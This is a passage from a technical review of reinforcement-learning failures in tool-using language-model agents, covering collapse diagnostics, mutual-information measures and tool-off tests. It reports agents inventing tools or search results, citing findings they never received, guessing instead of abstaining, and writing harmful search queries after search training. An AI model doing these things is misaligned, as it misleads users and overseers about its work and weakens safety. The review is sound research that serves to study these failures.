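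Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model with standard GRPO and with LLDS. The model made about one search per question under both methods, but only the run with standard GRPO collapsed. In their runs, the frequency of valid searches also stayed almost constant while entropy rose sharply, so an increase in searching did not cause the collapse.

Constant calling could still make a breakdown more damaging. A fault in the call format affects every rollout if the agent always opens a call, whereas an agent that sometimes answers in text can still earn reward on those rollouts. None of these studies tests this by varying only the tool-use rate.

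### Faults in the training set-up

Hao and colleagues attribute one breakdown to a simpler cause, a mismatch in the prompts. When they used SFT before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B did well at first, but then its score fell to zero. The reinforcement learning software inserted an empty reasoning block before each action to turn off the model's reasoning mode, but the SFT examples did not contain these blocks.

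*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a similar mismatch with the standard conversation template of QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. It also warns against forgetting to mask tool outputs during training.

Extra rewards for individual turns can also do harm. According to the guide, poorly designed rewards made a tool-calling agent up to 14 percentage points worse. In one case, an agent took 56 turns and got none of its actions right. After the developers adjusted the rewards to match the quality of each action, it took 28 turns and got all of them right.

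## Which failures do reward and entropy curves not show?

Reward and entropy curves do not show whether an agent's behaviour depends on the task it faces, or what the agent would do if its tools failed. Researchers have measured several such failures, but some of the most worrying possibilities have so far only been inferred.

| Possible failure | Test that would reveal it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
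| Reasoning no longer depends on the task | Try to match each passage of reasoning to its task | Measured |
| An irrelevant detail in the prompt triggers tool calls | Ask the same question with and without the detail | Measured with artificial training data |
| Updates become unstable in text that follows tool outputs | Track the largest probability changes separately for that text | One small demonstration |
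| Text answers have become poor, but the agent never gives any | Remove the tools | Inferred until someone runs the test |
| The agent invents tools or search results | Withhold the tool it needs, or make searches return nothing | Measured |
| Refusals weaken once the agent has begun to search | Run safety tests in which a search comes first | Measured, but only with a forced search |

### The Echo Trap

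Early work suggested that standard training curves could warn of a collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three small games, using GRPO and PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate future reward. In one game, the agent chose between two gambles with suggestive names. It first reasoned in varied ways about what the names might mean, but later repeated stock phrases. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap", in which training reinforces a rewarded line of reasoning until the agent repeats it regardless of its merit.

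Several curves changed before performance fell. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards among PPO rollouts dropped sharply at step 40, but average reward didn't collapse until around step 90. Entropy often became erratic, and runs usually did not recover after the size of the gradient spiked.

Reward was a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Some rollouts earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described a situation that did not exist in the game. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the average reasoning passage shrank from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps. An agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, almost as many as the 21.5% solved by the agent that reasoned.

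### Reasoning that fits any task

Many of the same researchers later found a kind of collapse that may not show up in entropy at all, which they call template collapse (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026, *RAGEN-2*). The agent's reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the task. For example, an agent might write in many different ways that it should study the board and move towards the goal, without mentioning anything specific to the board.

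If $X$ is the task, including everything in the model's context, and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Entropy curves approximate $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety of reasoning within a single task. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which task the agent was given.

Suppose an agent faces two equally common tasks and has four plans. At first it chooses equally between two plans on one task and between the other two on the second. Its entropy within each task is 0.693 nats, and the mutual information between task and plan is also 0.693 nats. If it then uses all four plans equally on both tasks, entropy doubles to 1.386 nats and mutual information falls to zero. The rising entropy would look like more exploration, even though the agent's choice of plan no longer depends on the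 task.

### Measuring dependence on the task

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long passages of text, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it by matching passages to tasks. The method takes $P$ tasks with $G$ reasoning passages each, all from ordinary training rollouts. The model then calculates how probable each passage would be under every task in the batch:

$$L_{i,k,j} = \ln \pi(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

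Here $Z_{i,k}$ is passage $k$ for task $i$. The simplest measure, retrieval accuracy, is the share of passages that are more probable under their own task than under any other. With 64 tasks, reasoning that ignored the task would score about 1.6%, the same as guessing.

A second measure compares each passage's probability under its own task with its average probability over all tasks:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left[L_{i,k,i} - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}\Big)\right]$$

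where $|Z_{i,k}|$ is the number of tokens. The result is zero if every passage is equally probable under every task. For monitoring, the researchers divide it by a running estimate of how much the second term varies across passages. Neither measure needs another model or extra rollouts.

Both measures have an upper limit. The term in square brackets cannot exceed $\ln P$, because the average includes the passage's own task. With eight tasks, the limit is 2.08 nats for a whole passage. The measures can therefore detect that reasoning has stopped distinguishing between tasks, but they are much less informative about how well it uses each task's details. For example, an agent that only copied each question into its reasoning would score highly.

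### Does mutual information predict success?

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on games, mathematics and other tasks for up to 400 updates. Without any remedy, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures.

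The correlation of 0.39 is moderate and accounts for about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranking, so individual runs can fail to follow the trend at all. The table shows four Sokoban runs that used different methods to select training tasks at each update.

| Tasks kept for each update | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy at that point | Entropy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
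| Those with most of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

In this comparison, the run with the highest success rate had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the run with the lowest success rate had the highest accuracy. High mutual information therefore does not show that an agent is doing well, though a fall in mutual information is still a good reason to inspect a run.

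Checking the output format can't replace measuring mutual information, which was low in some runs even though nearly all their responses were in the required format.

### Why might reasoning stop depending on the task?

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. Part of each update comes from differences in reward between rollouts for the same task. Another part comes from regularisation, such as an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which applies whatever the rewards are. For a task $x$, the size of the reward-driven part has an upper limit:

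$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ depends on how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. With a reward of 0 or 1, the square root is 0.5 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.14 for one it solves 98% of the time. If every rollout earns the same reward, regularisation is all that remains.

The researchers sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance. As expected, the reward-driven part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation part stayed about the same.

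GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes small differences in reward count for more. The paper shows that this also amplifies any randomness in the rewards. Tasks with little reward variance may therefore produce noisy updates under GRPO instead of weak ones.

Another experiment trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks at every step. The agent that learned from the quarter with the highest reward variance solved 21.1% of puzzles and scored 0.95 on the mutual-information measure. The agent that learned from the quarter with the lowest variance solved 11.0% and scored 0.73. Entropy was similar for the two agents, at 2.02 and 1.87.

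This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but weaker evidence that regularisation causes the collapse. The paper proves that an agent kept close enough to its starting model keeps a similar level of mutual information. In supplementary runs, mutual information stayed stable with either a penalty for moving away from the starting model or an entropy bonus, but fell sharply in the baseline run. Noise in the rewards may contribute more to the collapse than regularisation does.

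### Filtering out uninformative tasks

The proposed remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering, ranks the tasks in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. Suppose eight tasks have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The first two account for 90%, so the agent learns only from those two. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight.

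With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. It made little difference on two math tasks where the agent already succeeded more than 90% of the time. With GRPO, the average gain over the four tasks was 3.7 percentage points, though the Frozen Lake score fell by 3.0 points. Filtering also stopped helping in a highly random version of Frozen Lake, because reward variance then mostly reflected luck.

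The filter alone would not bring back text answers in an agent that always calls tools. A group in which all eight rollouts use a tool can still have high reward variance, so the filter would keep it.

### Do the tool calls depend on the task?

Mutual information can also describe the choice $m$ between calling a tool and answering in text:

$$I(X;m) = H(m) - H(m \mid X)$$

An agent that always uses tools on half its tasks and never on the rest has a mutual information of 0.693 nats between task and tool use. An agent that chooses at random on every task has none, although its tool-use rate is also 50%. At a rate of 100%, mutual information is zero because the choice is always the same. A constant choice is harmless if every task needs a tool, so the test also requires knowing which tasks do.

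Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, sorted questions by whether the starting model could answer them without tools in any of five attempts. They compared two agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Search-R1, a search agent, was trained with a reward for correct answers, while their own agent was trained with a method that gives separate credit to each stage of a tool call. On questions the starting model could answer alone, their agent's tool-use rate was 53% lower than Search-R1's, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher. An average tool-use rate over all questions would not show on which questions an agent had made fewer tool calls.

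Tool calls can also depend on the wrong part of a prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python was useful. They added an irrelevant label to every factual question, such as a tag resembling an entry in a web index. Searching was useful whenever the label appeared during training, so a reward for correct answers could not discourage agents from searching in response to the label.

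The researchers then added the same tag to grade-school mathematics problems. The agent searched on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test that measured only final answers would have missed the extra searches.

Training with labels suggesting code on the mathematics problems did not lead to a similar rise in Python calls on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics. Code labels on factual questions also had little effect, raising searches by at most 3.5 points. The habit therefore seems to require both a tool the agent has learned to use well and a label that suggests that tool.

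### Instability after tool outputs

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a problem in the updates themselves. The problem concerns the probability ratios by which methods such as GRPO weight each token, measured here against a reference policy. Tool outputs can put the model in situations that the reference policy would rarely have reached, where it gives low probabilities to the tokens that follow. The ratio can then become very large. The variance of the gradient grows with the average squared ratio:

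$$\text{Var}[\hat g] \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

An average can hide a few tokens with very large ratios. Suppose one token in a hundred has a ratio of 20 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The average log-ratio, a common measure of how far the policy has moved, is only 0.03. The average squared ratio is about 5, and most of it comes from that one token.

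Microsoft's demonstration tracked the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio, separately for text that followed tool outputs and text that did not. It rose steadily after tool outputs but stayed stable or fell elsewhere. Overall reward, loss and entropy did not reveal this rise while it was happening. Restricting what the tools could return prevented most of it.

The evidence is thin. It comes from a small, short experiment with an open-weight model, and the account includes no success rates or number of repeated runs. Microsoft reports seeing the same pattern in long production runs but has not published the data. The evidence is a good reason to plot separate curves for text after tool outputs, especially for an agent that calls tools in every rollout, but it does not show how often the problem leads to failure.

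### What can a missing branch hide?

Suppose 1,000 test rollouts contain no text-only answers. If the true rate of such answers is $q$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3%, so a million rollouts could still contain about 3,000 text-only answers.

This bound assumes that rollouts are independent and that future tasks resemble those in the test. Eight rollouts on each of 125 questions would give less information about other questions than one rollout on each of 1,000. The bound also stops applying if something such as a tool outage changes the agent's choice.

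The test doesn't measure how good the text answers would be. Even if three text answers appeared and all were correct, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, since $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. A tool-off test with 1,000 questions would measure accuracy to within about 3 points.

A tool-off test can either remove the tool from the prompt or describe the tool but block its use. Ma and colleagues removed it. They considered blocking it, which would keep the prompt the same as in training, but regarded this as an artificial change. Blocking may be more realistic for predicting behaviour during an outage, because a deployed agent would probably still see the tool in its prompt.

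Without such a test, we can only infer that text answers are poor. The tool-use rate cannot replace the test, because Hu and colleagues trained three agents that reached similar accuracy with very different rates.

### When the right tool is missing

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, then tested it on requests that required a specific tool it did not have. A language model judged whether the agent invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

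| Training | Invented or misused tools, none available | Invented or misused tools, irrelevant one available | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before tool use | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Reward doubled while the agent became much less reliable outside its training conditions. Its scores on general instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either.

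Yin and colleagues attribute most of the rise to reasoning. But the version without reasoning also improved much less at the task, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of successful training. Training on mathematics without tools also increased invented calls, which suggests that practice with tools is not the only cause. The problem varies greatly between models. Qwen3-8B invented tools in only about 5% of cases when none was available, with or without its reasoning mode.

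### When a search finds nothing

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. If wrong answers received −1 and admissions of ignorance received 0, guessing would have the higher expected reward only when its chance of being correct was above 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes most training of search agents as centred on correctness and proposes rewarding appropriate refusals to answer.

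In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this with 557 questions. They removed the passages containing the answers, then had the search tool report that it had found no reliable results. The table gives results for two question sets, Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

| Agent | Accuracy with the passages present | Declined to answer when search found nothing | Gave a wrong answer when search found nothing |
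|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.5% / 40.3% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 92.6% / 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5% / 28.0% | 90.7% / 97.3% | 7.4% / 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8% / 32.0% | 99.6% / 100.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1% / 58.3% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 46.3% / 47.0% |

Search-R1 looked better than either Qwen3 model in the ordinary test. But when searches failed, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong attempts, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. Claude Opus 5.5 also rarely declined to answer, but it answered more than 40% of the questions correctly from memory.

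These results show a serious hidden failure in Search-R1, but not how much of it came from reinforcement learning. The agents differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test the model that Search-R1 started from.

### When a tool returns an error

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, under realistic faults. When the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, accuracy fell by roughly 30%. Misspelled or reworded text reduced it by less than 5%. The test gives credit only for a correct call after the error, which is reasonable for a timeout. After an authorisation failure, though, telling the user might be better than trying again.

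Training can make agents more robust to faults they have not seen. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered requests and misleading tool descriptions, but without runtime errors. The training still closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that runtime errors caused.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can be robust to changes in their tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), one such agent kept 99% of its usual accuracy when the format of tool outputs changed. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also did far better than those trained by imitation in tests that redirected them to different tools or values.

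### Do refusals survive search training?

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to answer harmless questions by searching. In ordinary tests with harmful requests, the trained agents refused about as strongly as the models they started from, with scores of 92.5 against 91.8 for Qwen and 97.1 against 96.2 for Llama.

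When a search came before the agent had a chance to refuse, the trained agents became more likely to make a series of harmful searches, and the safety scores of their queries were up to 69.6% lower than those of the original models. Even in ordinary tests, the Llama agent often wrote harmful search queries despite its high refusal score, so safety tests need to examine tool calls as well as final answers.

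Adding a penalty based on the model's internal representation of its queries restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

An agent that habitually searches first might reach this weaker state on its own. This is an inference, because the researchers forced the early search and did not compare agents with different natural rates of tool use.

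## Are the abilities an agent stops using lost?

Agents trained to use tools can usually still answer without them, and most score at least as well without tools as the models they started from. But reinforcement learning can make some correct solutions much rarer, and a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is easy to mistake for one the model has lost. Most tests so far use short questions, and few involve agents that call a tool almost every time.

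### Erased, suppressed or never learned

A trained agent may fail at a task because the model never had the ability, training erased it, or training suppressed it, meaning that the agent still has the ability but does not show it under its usual conditions. Researchers need to test both the starting model and the trained agent to tell these cases apart.

| Ability | Starting model | Trained agent, usual conditions | Trained agent, changed conditions |
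|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Suppressed | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Never learned | Fails | Fails | Fails |

There are four main ways to change the conditions:

- Take the tools away, so that the agent has to answer in text.
- Change the prompt or the format of tool calls. The collapsed model that Hao and colleagues tested, for example, could still call tools in a different format.
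- Sample many attempts, which can reveal an ability that the agent rarely uses.
- Retrain the agent briefly on a few examples. If it recovers the ability much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, the ability was probably not erased. None of the studies below tried this.

The starting model also needs to be tested with more than one prompt, because the first may not bring out all its abilities. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions to the system prompt of Qwen3-4B, and its score on multi-turn tool-calling tasks rose from 22.7% to 37.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 39.4%. Comparing the trained model under the new prompt with the untrained model under the old one would have made an ability the model already had look like a result of training.

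Erasure is the hardest of the three to show, since another prompt might still bring the ability back. Showing it also requires a baseline from before training. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images, records how often the model answers each question correctly with and without a tool before reinforcement learning starts. It uses these counts to decide where to reward tool calls, but they could also be a baseline for measuring later losses.

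### Measuring rare successes

The usual way to look for rare abilities is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts solves a task. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ rollouts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number of correct ones, $c$. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ rollouts would contain a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

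The fraction is the share of groups made up entirely of failures. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, pass@1 is 6.25% and pass@8 is 50%, because a random half of the rollouts includes the correct one half the time. Treating 1/16 as the true success rate and calculating $1-(15/16)^8$ would give 40%. This shortcut underestimates pass@8 on average, while the formula above is unbiased.

At $k=1$, the measure is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, it approximates the share of tasks that a model can solve at all. It can miss tasks that the model rarely solves, since a model that fails a task 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it, at 95% confidence. Guessing can also inflate the measure, because 16 random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question include the right answer 99% of the time.

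If an agent answers in text only once in 1,000 rollouts, even 256 attempts will usually include no text answers, so testing with the tools turned off is a better way to measure its text answers.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after GRPO training on mathematics with a reward for correct answers. The models had no tools. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by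 about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the grade-school problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

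But pass@256 can fall even if training erased nothing. If the success rate on a problem drops from 5% to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from almost 100% to 23%, though the model can still write the solution. Making the trained models' output more random recovered only a little of the lost coverage, and the researchers did not try retraining.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might also go further if models could interact with an environment over several turns, as agents do. Researchers have continued to debate training without tools. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view to Yue and colleagues in its title.

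### Do tools enlarge what a model can solve?

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools remove the limit that Yue and colleagues found. Their proof uses a problem whose solution includes the output of a function that behaves as if it were random, much like the hash functions used in cryptography. A model with Python can run the function, but a model without it has to guess the result. If the output has $m$ bits, the probability of a particular solution $y^*$ is

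$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^*) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

For a 256-bit output, the last factor is about $10^{-77}$. No realistic number of attempts would make up for that.

They also argue, more practically, that a program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas writing out every check in text would not fit in any model's context.

In the other half of the proof, which matters more for tool saturation, Lin and Xu assume that a model with tools can still produce every text solution, because it can decline to call the tool. This is true in principle, but training can make declining very unlikely. Their theorem counts a solution only if its probability is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and a model without tools produces a given text solution with 1% probability. If an agent's text answers are as good as that model's but it answers in text only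 once in 1,000 rollouts, the probability falls to 0.001%. The solution then no longer counts, although the agent's ability to produce it has only been suppressed.

In their experiments, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with Python and compared it with the untrained model working in text.

| Test | Agent with Python, pass@1 | Untrained model in text, pass@1 | Agent with Python, pass@256 | Untrained model in text, pass@256 |
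|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The agent stayed ahead of the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 256. On Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard problems, it solved about 79 that the untrained model never solved and failed about nine that the untrained model solved. It also led by around 9 points on the most abstract problems, which are the least suited to computation.

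These results are good evidence that an agent with Python can solve more problems than the same model without it. They do not show how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from training, because the comparison changes both at once. The nine lost problems are also hard to interpret without testing the agent with the tool off, because it might still be able to solve them in text or might have missed them by chance.

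Lin and Xu also came close to creating tool saturation on purpose. They changed the training method to encourage the agent to use code earlier, and it began using Python in nearly every response to AIME 2025 problems. Its accuracy did not change noticeably. Testing it without Python would also have shown whether its text answers had worsened.

### Does the narrowing appear in agents?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the many-attempts test with a search agent and also varied the maximum number of searches per attempt, because some questions require an agent to use the result of one search to choose the next. To find a film director's nationality, for example, an agent may first have to look up who directed the film. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help.

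The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding correct answers. For comparison, they trained another copy with SFT on expert rollouts for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. "Bridge" questions need a chain of two searches, while "comparison" questions need two independent ones.

| Questions | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved | After SFT |
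|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison, with search | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Bridge, with search | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On bridge questions, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 36.3% to 33.5% but raised the number of questions solved within 64 attempts, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

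The gain on bridge questions is too small to be conclusive. If the two models were equally able, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Across both kinds of search question, the split is ten to two, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The starting model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions, since a question it can solve 1% of the time would go unsolved in 64 attempts more often than not.

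Zhai and colleagues' own analysis supports the more modest conclusion that training shifted probability towards useful strategies the starting model already had. The analysis showed no sign that reinforcement learning had narrowed the agent's searches. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning tried 46, and the model trained by SFT tried only 15. The SFT model also failed nine bridge questions that the reinforcement learning agent solved, and solved only one that the agent failed.

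A much larger agent improved both with one attempt at a task and with many. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token. The team trained one version of this largest model for office work, in which the agent runs code and shell commands to produce files. A language model scored the files, and the team counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

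During training, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%, so the share of tasks that the agent failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. Most of the gain in pass@1 came from solving tasks more reliably, since the gap between the two measures halved, but the agent also solved tasks that it had previously failed in every attempt.

The K2 Team gives two warnings about its measurements. First, the average reward leaves out attempts that ran too long. Counting them as failures makes little difference for office work, but a separate search agent's average score then rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%, instead of from 55.4% to 61.8%. The team could not verify that these attempts would have failed. Second, long attempts finish later and end up in later batches, so batches from different stages of training may not be comparable.

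There are other reasons to be cautious about the pass@k figures. They come from training tasks, although the agent also improved on GDPval, a separate test of professional work, from 45.2% to 58.7%. The share of attempts with an invalid tool call fell from 32% at the start of training to 0.1%, so the model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved tasks all along if it had written its calls correctly. And 32 attempts per task may be too few to reveal the kind of narrowing that Yue and colleagues sometimes saw only after hundreds.

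### What can agents do when the tools are gone?

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two image-reading agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with and without their tools. Both are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and write code to edit images or calculate. In the tests without tools, the prompt forbade code and asked the agents to reason in text.

Neither agent showed a general loss of ability. With code forbidden, DeepEyesV2 scored higher than the original Qwen2.5-VL on 13 of 15 tests, and Thyme did so on 12. Agents trained by Hu and colleagues also improved in the tool-off test, including the one that had almost stopped calling tools.

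Guo and colleagues also compared results on individual problems. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, and for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. This is weaker evidence of retention than it seems, because a problem counted as solvable without tools even if only a separate model, which the researchers had trained to reason in text, solved it. The agent itself could have lost the ability to solve that problem in text.

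DeepEyesV2's tool calls did about as much harm as good. When it called a tool, it corrected an answer it had gotten wrong without tools in 9.3% of cases, and gave a wrong answer where it had been right without tools in 9.4%.

DeepEyesV2 did lose accuracy on some tests when it could not write code. To find out why, Guo and colleagues let the model write its usual calls but replaced the results with an empty placeholder. The table shows some of the largest changes.

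| Test | Qwen2.5-VL | DeepEyesV2 with tools | Calls with empty results | Code forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (detailed images) | 37.0% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 33.1% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 45.6% | 52.2% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | 34.6% | 37.8% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 86.4% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |

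On ChartQA, forbidding code lowered DeepEyesV2's score by 4.8 points, but letting it write code and emptying the results lowered it by only 1.0. Most of the loss came from preventing the agent from writing calls, rather than from withholding what the calls returned. TreeBench shows a similar pattern. These are the two tests on which the agent without code scored below Qwen2.5-VL. Suppression explains those low scores better than erased abilities do, since the agent did well again once it could follow its usual format, even with empty results.

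On MathVerse, however, accuracy fell about as much when the code results were empty as when code was forbidden, so the results themselves seem to have been useful.

Thyme's results also suggest that the prompt can distort a tool-off test. Its MathVerse score fell from 47.3% to 41.6% when the prompt forbade code, a drop of more than 200 of the test's 3,940 questions. But Thyme had called a tool on only 123 questions across all six mathematics tests. The missing calls cannot explain the whole drop, so the new instructions probably lowered accuracy on questions that Thyme would have answered in text anyway.

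Ma and colleagues found that describing a zoom tool in the prompt but blocking its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with leaving the tool out of the prompt. A test that blocks a tool but keeps its description in the prompt could therefore make a model's ability to answer without the tool look much weaker than it is.

### Separating the model's gains from the tool's

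Ma and colleagues also worked out how much of an agent's improvement depends on its tool. Let $A_{\text{on}}$ be accuracy with the tool available and $A_{\text{off}}$ accuracy without it, and let $G = A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{off}}$ be the gap between them. If $\Delta$ means the change since the start of training, then

$$\Delta A_{\text{on}} = \Delta A_{\text{off}} + \Delta G$$

The first term on the right is improvement in the model itself, and the second is the change in what the tool adds. The researchers summed the absolute value of each term over training. The second term made up 30% of the combined total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy without the tool rose throughout training for both models, so practice with the tool did not weaken their ability to answer directly.

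For Qwen3-VL, the gap between accuracy with and without the tool shrank during training because the model learned to answer more questions on its own, which left fewer mistakes for the tool to correct. Accuracy with the tool was still rising, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the model lost skill at using the tool.

The models probably never learned to solve the hardest questions with the zoom tool. After training, calls to the tool corrected more of the questions that the models had originally failed without it, but showed little improvement on those that the models still could not answer unaided. Qwen2.5-VL failed 271 of these remaining questions without calling the tool, and in a sample of 100, the researchers judged that it should have called the tool in 82.

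Other agents have similar gaps. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning made an agent better at completing a task after a failed command, but this remained the weakest of the abilities measured. Since the score rose during training, its low final value is not evidence that the agent lost the ability. The paper suggests that such skills may need their own training data.

An agent that abandons a tool may still be able to use it. The small model in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* almost stopped calling Python, but the code in most of its remaining calls still ran. The model chose when to make those calls, though, so its code might fail more often if it had to use Python on every problem.

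*Tool-to-Self* (2026) aims to train an agent that can do the tool's work itself and no longer needs the tool once deployed. During training, it gradually replaces real tool results with results the model simulates, while a copy of the model that sees the real results acts as a teacher. If this succeeds, the agent would stop using the tool entirely without having lost the underlying skill.

### Does general knowledge survive?

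Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on four general benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning on tool calls.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns and common sense) | 65.8 | 66.5 |

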